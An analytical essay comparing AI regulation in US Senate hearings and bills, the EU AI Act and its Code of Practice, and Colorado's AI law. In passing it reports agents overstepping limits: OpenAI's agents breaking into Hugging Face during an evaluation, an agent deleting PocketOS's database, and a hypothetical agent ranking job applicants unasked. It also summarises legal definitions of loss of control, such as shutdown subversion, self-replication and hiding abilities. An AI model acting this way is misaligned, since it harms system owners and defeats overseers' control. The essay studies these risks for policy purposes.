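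Blumenthal, Durbin, Graham, Coons and Booker also spoke with regret of mistakes or inaction on social media that they did not want to repeat. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, blamed Section 230, the liability shield for online services. Altman objected that ChatGPT differs from social media because a person uses it alone to produce text, and any spreading happens elsewhere. A senator could fully accept that objection and still want to regulate AI early, because the regret was about Congress's own record.

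Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, made the best argument against IBM's position. She said a user can ask the same model for a joke or for material for election fraud, so it would be hard to classify under a law that sorts systems by use. Her point applies to any general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many tasks and has no single intended purpose.

Few speakers described AI as something that acts by itself. Graham asked whether a drone could select its own target, and Altman said it could but that nobody should allow it. Marcus told the senators twice about Auto-GPT, free software built on OpenAI's technology that could write code and use the internet with little supervision. He wanted an outside agency to check such products for security risks before release. No senator asked him a follow-up question about Auto-GPT.

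### How the two sponsors' fears differed

During the May hearing, Blumenthal read an old remark by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Marcus told the senators he didn't think jobs were Altman's worst fear, and that Altman hadn't yet said what was. Altman answered that he feared the industry would cause significant harm to the world.

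Ten weeks later, Blumenthal opened the July hearing, whose transcript the committee also published as *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), with the public's image of a device "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating", and said this was no longer science fiction. He worried about a system that was "in effect, programmed to resist any turning off". In May he had warned that companies would outmanoeuvre a new agency that lacked money and scientists, but by July he had decided that the country needed one and that it should research countermeasures as well as write rules. He thought both parties could support licences for companies doing high-risk development, testing by third parties, legal limits on AI in elections and nuclear warfare, and transparency requirements, including watermarks.

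Blumenthal said he was alarmed because people in Connecticut and elsewhere kept telling him that AI was "scary", and because the witnesses' written testimony had reinforced their fears. Amodei expected that within two or three years AI might supply the missing steps for making biological weapons. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist whose research underlies modern AI, named four factors in the danger that governments could act on: who has access to a system, whether it acts as intended, how capable it is, and how much it can affect the world. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who studies how people can keep control of AI, asked for a kill switch that must operate if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself.

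This is decent evidence that testimony can change what a legislator worries about. But a chair has a large say in who testifies, which weakens the evidence, because a senator already anxious about runaway machines might well have invited these three witnesses. Blumenthal also kept calling job losses a nightmare, so his new fear had not replaced that one.

Hawley's main concern in July was the companies that control AI. He said "the true nightmare" would be a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled the technology, and he spent his first round of questions on Google's stake in Anthropic. When Amodei explained that Anthropic trained its model on a list of ethical principles, Hawley replied that what counts as ethical depends on who controls the technology.

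Hawley had made his preference for lawsuits clear in May, when he said that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate and asked the witnesses, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Marcus thought lawsuits would be too slow. By July, Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, and at the September 2026 hearing on rogue agents, Hawley was still insisting that companies should pay. His consistent position over those three years has concerned corporate power and the courts rather than what AI is. At the first hearing, he said he didn't know whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb.

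### How far industry supplied the senators' ideas

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, by Rachel Leach, argues that the technology industry shaped much of what senators believed about AI. Leach sorted the witnesses at all six hearings by the interest they represented, then coded 15 hours of testimony by theme, one to six lines at a time. Leach found three prominent understandings of AI in the testimony.

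The first is that AI will bring tremendous benefits. Altman told senators that OpenAI hoped to build tools that would one day help with climate change and cancer, and he is quoted as adding that current systems couldn't yet do so. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the caveat. The second is that AI is inevitable, so nobody can stop or pause it. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, is that American companies must stay ahead because they build American values into the technology, and that heavy regulation would be un-American. In Leach's view, each idea makes strict rules harder to argue for, and together they draw attention away from harms that AI already causes.

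The paper describes the participants as overwhelmingly from industry and in one place puts industry's share at ten of sixteen, but its appendix lists 21 witnesses. The appendix labels eight of them, including Altman, Montgomery and Amodei, only as "tech industry". Three more, including Marcus and Bengio, have that label and another, and two are listed as formerly in the industry. Industry's share is therefore 38% counting only the first eight, 52% with the three who have two labels, and 62% with the two former industry members as well. The two higher figures include Marcus, although he told senators that the big companies' plan amounted to "Trust us" and asked why anyone should.

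Leach illustrates the themes with representative quotations but doesn't count how often each theme came up, so readers have to trust the selection. Some of the quotations look different in context. The paper presents Russell's estimate that human-level AI would be worth $14 quadrillion as an inflated promise of benefits. In his testimony, Russell uses the figure to explain why companies will keep building the technology, then turns to Alan Turing's warning that machines will eventually take control. The paper also quotes Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on "an American way of putting things in place" just before a witness's case for leaving the market alone, but she was calling for guardrails and for Congress to stop leaving that work to other countries.

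For the claim that the AI genie is out of the bottle, Leach quotes an NVIDIA executive and then Booker, who uses the same metaphor. But Booker spoke before the executive, using the metaphor at the first hearing, while the executive spoke at the third. Blumenthal likewise mentioned AI's promise of curing cancer before any witness had spoken.

The industry may still have influenced lawmakers, because much of their contact took place outside the hearings, where an analysis of testimony can't measure its effect. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reports that Altman dined with dozens of lawmakers the night before he testified and that several told CNBC they were impressed. During the hearing, Blumenthal and Booker both mentioned earlier private conversations with him.

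Some of these ideas were circulating long before 2023. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) analysed 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress from 2017 to 2019, and 4.9 million by the public. Software sorted the tweets by whether they presented AI as an issue of economic innovation, ethics or competition between countries.

| Frame | Share of Congress's AI tweets | Share of the public's AI tweets |
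|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 28% | 19% |
| Ethics | 28% | 5% |
| Competition | 13% | 4% |

Members of Congress were talking about AI's economic promise and rivalry with China at least four years before Altman testified. They may have picked up both themes from industry lobbyists, but the tweets don't show whether they did. Schiff had no separate category for AI that escapes human control, and notes that a safety frame has since grown more popular. The comparison with the 2023 hearings suggests that fear of losing control of AI was the newer theme, though nobody has run the same count on later years.

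Schiff also found that congressional attention to AI in general and to its economic side rose after public attention did, but the public's messages about ethics were not followed by such a rise. Blumenthal's account of his constituents implies that members may have become more responsive to public anxiety since 2019.

Leach's claim about inevitability is better supported, at least where inevitability was an argument against a pause. In March 2023 an open letter had called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Blumenthal told the first hearing that the rest of the world wouldn't wait, and Booker said nobody would pause. Even Marcus, who had signed the letter, agreed that a pause was unrealistic. Leach also says that Blumenthal and Altman were unwilling to consider regulation that would slow development or limit the companies' power. But Altman had asked for a licensing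 agency, and Blumenthal put licences on his list in July. Licences that an agency can refuse or withdraw would slow development and limit the companies' power.

The argument would be stronger if it started from the licence. Altman proposed it before any senator at the hearing did, and his company would have been among the best prepared to get one. He acknowledged that a large firm could carry a regulatory burden that a small one couldn't, and asked Congress to spare start-ups and open-source developers. Marcus warned that licensing could shut out small competitors while changing little. Industry influence may therefore have produced a demand for one kind of strict regulation, which doesn't fit well with the view that industry mainly wanted to be left alone.

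The result also depends on Leach's view of the technology, which is that AI models copy patterns, that they "only predict" and don't learn, and that AI will never do what its promoters promise. On that view, a senator who expects AI to make discoveries or evade its operators has misunderstood it by definition. Yet Altman gave the senators almost the same description in his written testimony. beSpacific's *Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing*, a post on a legal research blog, quotes him calling the models "large-scale statistical prediction machines" similar to a phone's auto-complete. Developers train language models to predict, but that doesn't limit what the trained models can accomplish. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Blumenthal's fear of autonomous systems out of control can't be dismissed as hype.

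The paper is more persuasive about what the hearings neglected. In the May transcript, for instance, AI's energy use comes up only in passing. But artists and workers got more attention than Leach suggests. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, spent much of her time in May on whether songwriters would have to consent to the use of their work and be paid for it. In July, Hawley entered into the record an article about the toll on the people who clean up ChatGPT's output.

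### From a licence to a test

In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a short framework for legislation that combined the regulator Blumenthal favoured with the lawsuits Hawley favoured. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would need a licence from an independent oversight body. The licence conditions would include testing models before release and reporting adverse incidents. People harmed by AI would be able to sue.

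Two years later, on 29 September 2025, the two senators introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill omits the licence and the right to sue, and would instead give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for advanced AI systems, mandatory for their developers. Developers would have to hand over a system's code, training data and weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) on request. Releasing a system without complying would bring a fine of at least $1 million a day.

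The bill sets no minimum test result for release. A developer that cooperated fully could release its system immediately, even after an alarming report. Marcus's drug-style review and Amodei's safety tests would both have prevented this. Instead of imposing licences, the bill would require the department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, including recommended licensing requirements. The department would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to nationalisation.

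The bill defines the systems it covers by the amount of computing used to train them. Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, had asked Altman in 2023 how a law should define what it covers. Altman said that a computing threshold would be easiest, but that it would be more accurate to ask what a model can do, such as help to create new biological agents. The sponsors chose a computing threshold of 10^26 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had used the same figure in the same words, so copying explains the number at least as well as Altman's advice does. Altman had also warned that any computing threshold would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. Under the bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

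What the sponsors thought could go wrong is clearest in the definition of an "adverse AI incident", since the main purpose of the testing is to estimate how likely such incidents are. The term covers:

- a loss-of-control scenario;
- a risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group will turn the system into a weapon;
- a threat to critical infrastructure;
- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets;
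- scheming behaviour, such as hiding a system's true abilities from its operators;
- an attempt at any of these.

The fourth item is odd because no laboratory test can establish whether a model will erode the labour market, whereas a department can test whether it will help with a cyberattack. Erosion is also hardly an incident. The item makes more sense as a record of what the sponsors had been saying since 2023, when Blumenthal's greatest fear was job losses and Hawley's was corporate concentration.

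Loss of control has seven alternative definitions, and only the last mentions harm. A system can qualify by subverting a shutdown mechanism, operating beyond the scope its designers intended, or behaving "contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, that phrase would cover a chatbot that ignores a word limit. The word "programming" also suits conventional software better than a trained model. Russell had told the sponsors that with language models "we don't even know what their objectives are". A tester who doesn't know what counts as a model's programming will have trouble saying when the model has departed from it.

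The bill's general definition of AI, by contrast, covers technology that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", wording that closely follows a federal statute of 2020. Yet a few paragraphs later the bill addresses the risk of AI that pursues other goals. Legal habit explains the general definition, while the concern about other goals seems to owe more to what the sponsors had come to believe. In July 2023, Blumenthal had already talked about machines that resist being turned off. The Hugging Face break-in can't explain the concern, because it happened ten months after the bill came out.

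The reason the licence disappeared is less clear. Hawley was the lead sponsor in 2025, after Republicans had won control of the Senate, and a testing programme in an existing department would suit someone who distrusts new agencies, though he had backed the licensing plan in 2023. Lobbying is another possibility, but the committee hasn't taken up the bill, so there are no committee amendments that might reveal it. Neither explanation requires the sponsors to have changed their minds about AI. If anything, they described it in more alarming terms in 2025, even though they asked for a weaker safeguard.

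The bill has gaps even in how it handles the dangers it describes. It treats subverting a shutdown mechanism as a loss of control, but doesn't require developers to build such a mechanism, a requirement Russell had asked for. The ban on deployment applies when a system leaves the developer's custody, so it wouldn't have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's evaluation, though the department could have tested such a system earlier. The bill defines an adverse incident at length but doesn't require anyone to report one. Biometric Update, a trade publication, contrasts the bill with the advice of Daniel Ho of Stanford, who thinks testing before release is important but insufficient and wants reports of what goes wrong afterwards. The department's yearly updates to Congress would only partly meet that need.

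The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day the sponsors introduced it, and the legislative tracking site wtfvote.us lists no later action in its entry, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. A separate House proposal for federal oversight of the most capable models, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dates from July 2026.

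## The EU AI Act: AI as a product with an intended purpose

While the Senate's testing bill waits in committee, the European Union already has a general AI law, the *EU AI Act* (2024). The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed its basic design in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The Council, in which national governments sit, and the elected European Parliament then negotiated changes, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its longest set of rules treats an AI system as a product that a company supplies for a stated use. In July 2026, the EU postponed those rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

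### A method borrowed from toys and machinery

The EU regulates toys, machinery and medical devices in broadly the same way. Legislators set general safety requirements, and standards bodies work out the technical details. Before selling a product, the manufacturer must show that it meets the requirements and put a CE mark on it. National authorities check products that are already on sale.

The 2021 proposal extended this method to AI. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, a system's risk class depends on its intended purpose, "in line with existing product safety legislation". The final Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider is usually the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name.

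For most products, it is sensible to start with the intended purpose. The maker of a tumour-detection program can test it on scans and needn't test it on unrelated tasks. Once testers know the purpose, they can choose suitable patients and decide how many missed tumours are too many.

The memorandum calls AI "a tool for people", not a product. The final law, the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), repeats the phrase in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. Taken literally, "tool" would suggest rules for users, but most of the duties fall on providers, so here, as in the Senate hearings, the word used for AI is a poor guide to the safeguard.

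The EU's legal powers explain the Act's design better than its drafters' idea of AI does. The proposal relies mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules to support the single market, and some member states were already considering their own AI laws. Drafters who thought of AI as an agent would have had to use much the same power, and product-safety law was the obvious model.

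The European Commission took the Act's procedure from product law, but it derived the safeguards largely from ethics guidelines that a group of 52 experts had written and more than 350 organisations had tried out. The drafters knew that AI might not behave like an ordinary product. In October 2020, the Council's presidency had issued conclusions calling for action on the "partially autonomous behaviour" of some systems, along with their opacity and bias.

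Industry may have influenced how strict the checks are. Of the 1,215 responses to the Commission's 2020 consultation, 352 came from businesses and their associations. More than half of the respondents who discussed enforcement, especially business associations, wanted companies to assess their own high-risk systems, with official checks afterwards. The Act lets most companies do this. But lobbying isn't the only plausible reason. Makers of many ordinary products already assess their own products, and the Commission thought independent assessors would need time to build capacity.

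### High-risk systems and conformity assessment

The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and leaves most AI systems almost unregulated. Most of its requirements apply to the high-risk systems in between.

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product already needs an independent safety assessment. The second covers uses listed in an annex, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration and justice. Most of the listed uses involve judgments about people, so the annex draws more on the idea of AI as a decision system, even though the surrounding law is about products.

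A listed system does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The provider makes this judgment, documents it and registers the system. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) states that an agent's classification depends on its application domain, not its architecture. If two companies sold identical software, one for sorting invoices and the other for sorting job applicants, only the second company's system would be high-risk.

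Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements. For a regulated product, this is part of the product's usual assessment. For most uses in the annex, the provider does the assessment itself, although some biometric systems must be assessed by an outside body. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark.

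The requirements are these:

- Risk management. The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, tests the system and repeats the process throughout its life.
- Data quality. Training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and the provider must look for biases in them.
- Logging. The system must record events automatically, so that someone can later reconstruct what happened.
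- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider states how accurate the system is and protects it against faults and attacks, including attempts to corrupt its training data.
- Human oversight. People must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it.

There are also duties to document the system and give deployers instructions.

The oversight rule comes closest to treating AI as something that might need restraining. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". The safe-state condition is a good one because stopping abruptly halfway through a database migration could cause damage. Oversight must also suit the system's level of autonomy, and overseers must remain aware of their tendency to trust the system too much. For some biometric identifications,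 two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These provisions all depend on a system's intended purpose. The Act even defines "performance" as the system's ability to achieve that purpose. Providers must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as foreseeable use outside that purpose.

### What "autonomy" adds to the definition

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is "designed to operate with ..." and that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to generate outputs. These outputs include "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" that can influence physical or virtual environments. The definition doesn't mention human intelligence, so it can cover the licence-plate readers that some city officials didn't regard as AI.

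The 2021 proposal had instead referred to "human-defined objectives", the same phrase as in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, and hadn't mentioned autonomy. The change may suggest that legislators had come to see AI as an agent. The Act's recitals give this some support. They describe autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and add that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose, which is awkward for a law organised around intended purpose.

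Copying is a better explanation for the wording, though. The recitals call for close alignment with the work of international organisations, and the final definition closely follows one that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in November 2023. "Autonomy" also has little effect on who must comply. The high-risk rules can cover a system with very little autonomy and exclude a highly autonomous one that nobody intends for a listed use.

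### Why general-purpose models got a separate chapter

Senator Hirono's objection, that a law can't easily sort general-purpose models by use, applies to intended purpose too. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) notes that the 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. A company offering a language model for no particular use would have had hardly any duties, while a small firm that adapted the model to mark exams would have had the full set, even if it knew nothing about how the developer had trained the model.

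The Council had started to change this before the release of ChatGPT, which people often credit with the change. A Council draft of November 2021 mentioned general-purpose AI, and the negotiating position that ministers adopted on 6 December 2022 would have extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. ChatGPT had come out only six days earlier, too late to have shaped that text. It probably affected the Parliament's position of June 2023, which put duties on the developers of the underlying models. ChatGPT's release therefore explains the urgency of the later negotiations better than it explains the original idea of regulating general-purpose AI.

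Lobbyists, however, pushed for lighter rules on model developers. In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 wasn't a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The logic of intended purpose implies the same conclusion, so legislators could have reached it without OpenAI's help. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for model developers in place of binding duties. France had a promising developer to protect in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. Negotiators reached a compromise in closed meetings that December, and the successive drafts show their changes but seldom the reasons for them.

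Under the compromise, every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. It must also document the model and give information to companies that build on it, unless it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and the model poses no "systemic risk". Providers have further duties if their model poses systemic risk, which means that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The European Commission can change the Act's threshold itself, whereas changing the one in the American bill would require a resolution of Congress.

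For a model with systemic risk, the provider must:

- evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

A model falls under these rules because of its capability, whatever its stated purpose. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes the law as regulating systems by their risks and models by their capabilities. The legislators had added a second idea of AI, the hazardous model, while keeping the idea of AI as a product with an intended purpose.

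### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail on how to evaluate a model or when a risk is too high, so the Commission appointed independent experts to draft a code. The experts spent nine months on the part about safety and security, according to their statement published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. That part covers only the most advanced models, which at the time included OpenAI's o3. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names Yoshua Bengio, who had testified before Blumenthal's subcommittee two years earlier, as one of the chairs. Another was Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

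The Code is voluntary, and a company may show in another way that it complies with the Act. A signatory writes a safety framework explaining how it will manage systemic risks. It then identifies its model's risks, estimates their likelihood and severity, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a signatory must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

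The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible sources include deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. This definition is narrower than the Hawley–Blumenthal one. The Code also covers the period after release, which the American bill neglects. Signatories have five days to report a serious security breach, which includes a model copying its own weights to another computer.

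The Act's recitals already mention problems of control and models that copy themselves, but recitals create no duties. The experts' Code requires signatories to look for these problems in every model it covers. The idea of AI as an agent therefore got its practical force more from appointed experts than from elected members.

Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, reports that early drafts of the list of mandatory risks also included infringements of fundamental rights. In the final version, these are among the other risks that companies should consider. That is odd for an Act whose list of high-risk uses is mainly about rights, and it suggests that the drafters of the two parts were worried about different things.

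The Code's main weakness is that each company sets its own standard for acceptable risk, subject to review by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Code is also optional. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, but Meta refused.

### An office agent starts screening job applicants

Suppose a vendor sells an agent that answers email, books meetings and updates spreadsheets. The agent runs on another company's general-purpose model. After a haulage firm has used it for a year, the personnel manager gives it 400 applications for a depot job and asks for the best 20.

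The agent is always an AI system under the Act. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents have no category of their own, and that the definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. Office work isn't on the list of high-risk uses, but filtering job applications is. The exception for preparatory tasks doesn't apply, because ranking applicants by their likely performance is profiling, which the exception excludes. The use is still high-risk even though the manager reads the shortlist and makes the final choice. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement is necessary for compliance but doesn't affect a system's class.

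So screening applicants is a high-risk use. Who must act as the provider is less clear and depends on how the vendor described the agent. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, a system presented as broadly useful has an intended purpose that includes high-risk uses, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. The vendor can avoid this only by consistently ruling out such uses in all its materials.

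| How the vendor presents the agent | Class while it only does office work | Provider once it screens applicants |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant for any task, with no exclusions | High-risk | Vendor |
| Terms of service exclude hiring, but an advertisement shows a recruiter using it | High-risk | Vendor |
| All materials clearly and consistently exclude hiring | Not high-risk | Haulage firm |

In the first two cases, the agent was high-risk even while it was only booking meetings. This will surprise many vendors, but it stops them from advertising an agent for everything and then denying responsibility for whatever goes wrong. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) welcomes the draft guidelines because the Act itself leaves unclear whether authorities can look past a provider's stated intentions. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

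In the third case, the haulage firm has changed the agent's purpose, which makes it the provider. It must then manage the risks, show that the data are suitable and assess conformity, for software it didn't build and a model it has never examined. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, generally requires the original provider to help with documents and technical access. But it exempts a provider that has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The haulage firm would therefore have the duties without a right to the information it needs to meet them, so it should probably buy software made for recruitment instead.

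*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper introducing a safety test for agents, takes a stricter view of a similar case. It argues that an employee's request can't change what a system is for, so the duties fall on the provider of the general-purpose agent. This argument is right for the first two rows of the table but hard to reconcile with the third, because the Act expressly covers deployers who change a system's purpose. The paper also suggests that the draft could make all general-purpose models high-risk, but the draft classifies systems, not models, which the Act regulates separately.

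### Where intended purpose fits poorly

The haulage firm's manager chose to use the agent for hiring. If the manager had only asked it to "sort out cover for the depot", the agent might have found the applications, installed a scoring tool and ranked the candidates without anyone asking it to. Hiring would then be a use that the vendor hadn't intended and the firm hadn't chosen. A regulator would probably still hold one of them responsible, but the rules on changing a system's purpose address what companies and people do, not what an agent does. *Regulating AI Agents* argues more generally that an agent's adaptability makes its context of use hard to determine in advance.

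In November 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a related warning by Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, that the Act's definition of an AI system may not capture agents' autonomous actions. On the wording alone, this worry seems overstated, because the definition's list of outputs is open-ended and a command to delete a database is an output that influences a virtual environment. The bigger problem is that an agent can meet the definition and still be subject to almost no duties.

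The PocketOS deletion shows this. Managing a car-rental database isn't a listed use, so if the vendor had consistently excluded high-risk uses, the Act would have required neither logs nor a stop button. It also wouldn't have required approval before destructive commands, though that might have saved the data.

Another gap is use before release, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation OpenAI was running, which is roughly the kind of activity legislators meant to exempt. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines those as tests of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the agents to break into another company.

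The exemption doesn't cover all internal use. A bank in Frankfurt that builds a credit-scoring system for its own staff to use has put it into service, because the Act counts "own use in the Union", but an American developer that uses an unreleased model only in California has not. Product law has long focused on the point of sale, which made sense when a machine still in the factory could hurt only the people inside.

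Harm can also come from several systems acting together. A retailer's buying agent, a supplier's sales agent and a bank's payment agent could react to one another's mistakes until the retailer has paid for ten years' stock of umbrellas, even if each provider had tested its own agent properly. The Act partly addresses this, since foreseeable misuse includes misuse resulting from interaction with "other AI systems". According to *Boiling the Frog*, the draft guidelines also treat systems linked in a single use as one system. But both rules help only if some part of the arrangement is high-risk, so they wouldn't help this retailer, because buying stock isn't a high-risk use.

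The best reply to these objections is in the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which agents usually run on. The European Commission says that autonomy and the use of tools can be decisive when it designates a model as having systemic risk. The Code requires developers to consider autonomous capabilities and agentic use. It also expects them to manage risks during development, so a developer that plans to release a model in the EU can't leave all the work until release. If the retailer, the supplier and the bank all use the same model, its developer may be the only company able to notice a pattern across all three.

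This answers part of the criticism, because the developer can make a model less likely to guess at passwords or ignore instructions, which improves every agent that runs on it. But the developer doesn't decide what access each customer grants or where the backups are, both of which mattered at PocketOS. The general-purpose chapter doesn't require deployers to get either right. A less capable model can also do the same damage without reaching the threshold for systemic risk.

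### The rules that apply in December 2026

The Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, and they became law in July 2026, a week before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Original bans; support for staff knowledge of AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
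| Transparency, including marks on synthetic content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marking by generators already on the market |
| New bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in the annex, including hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Developers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

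The postponement happened because the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. If a provider follows official European standards, its system is presumed to comply. Product-safety law also depends on such standards to turn "appropriate" accuracy into something an engineer can measure. By late October 2026, the European Parliament's researchers could find only one published standard, on quality management. For general-purpose models, the Commission hasn't requested any standards and relies on the Code, but following the Code doesn't bring the same presumption.

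Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has mainly given itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who finds its treatment of agents too weak could criticize the changes in much the same way, because they keep the core requirements and the reliance on intended purpose.

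Two changes do go further. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the AI Office now supervises both, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure. This suits agents because the same officials can examine the model's behaviour and the permissions the system gives it. The new bans also don't depend only on a system's intended purpose. They cover systems built to make the forbidden images and systems that lack adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce them, so a provider can't escape the bans by describing its product as something else.

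The high-risk rules will not apply to the haulage firm's agent for another year, although data-protection and discrimination law already apply to the screening. If the agent is on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only after its design changes significantly. Vendors update agents so often that such a change may come soon, but the Act leaves unclear which updates count as significant.

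## Colorado's law on automated decisions: AI as a tool that may discriminate

Colorado passed a law covering hiring software shortly before the EU did and, like the EU, has delayed its rules. In May 2024 Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI Act, *Senate Bill 24-205* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). It required companies to look for bias in software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. In May 2026 Polis signed a replacement that no longer requires most of that work. The legislature's idea of AI seems to have changed much less than the safeguards it requires.

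### Which systems the 2024 Act covered

Most of the Act's duties applied only to "high-risk" systems. A system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one. Consequential decisions were those that significantly affected whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident could get education, work, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

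An output was a substantial factor if it came from an AI system, assisted the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. This test was easy to meet. If software ranked applicants and a manager used the ranking to help choose, the ranking counted, even if the manager departed from it for some applicants. A stricter test would have let companies escape the law by having an employee approve the software's outputs without reviewing them.

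Colorado's law classified a system as high-risk mainly by what it did in use, whereas the EU Act goes by its intended purpose. An office agent that began ranking job applicants without being asked would have become high-risk once its ranking fed into a hiring decision, and the employer would have been its deployer.

The Act also excluded a long list of technologies, including calculators, spell-checkers and video games, unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The list changed nothing, because a system that wasn't a substantial factor in such a decision already didn't count as high-risk.

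### What developers and deployers had to do

Both developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The Act defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their race, sex, age, disability, limited English or another protected characteristic. By including the word "unlawful", the Act left the hardest question, which differences are illegal, to existing discrimination law.

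A developer had to give deployers a summary of its training data, the system's known limitations and an account of how it had evaluated the system for performance and bias. Deployers had more to do:

- Risk management. They had to run a programme for finding and reducing risks of discrimination, with a recognised framework as the yardstick, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
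- Impact assessment. At least once a year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification, they had to write down the system's purpose, data, risks of discrimination, performance metrics and monitoring.
- Annual review. They had to check that the system was not causing discrimination.
- Notice. They had to tell people about the system before the decision, and give the main reasons afterwards if the decision went against them.
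- Correction. People could correct wrong personal data that the system had used.
- Appeal. People could appeal against an adverse decision, to a human reviewer if technically feasible.

Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessment if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data.

Most of these safeguards are procedural. Notices, reasons and appeals would make just as much sense if people scored the applications. The annual review comes closest to a technical safeguard, since a company can hardly do it without measuring the system's results. But the Act never directly ordered a test or set a passing score. The assessment had to include "any metrics" the deployer used, so a deployer could omit metrics if it used none, though it would then have trouble showing reasonable care. The Act didn't require logs of individual decisions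 or a way to shut the system down.

### Finding bias in a year of hiring

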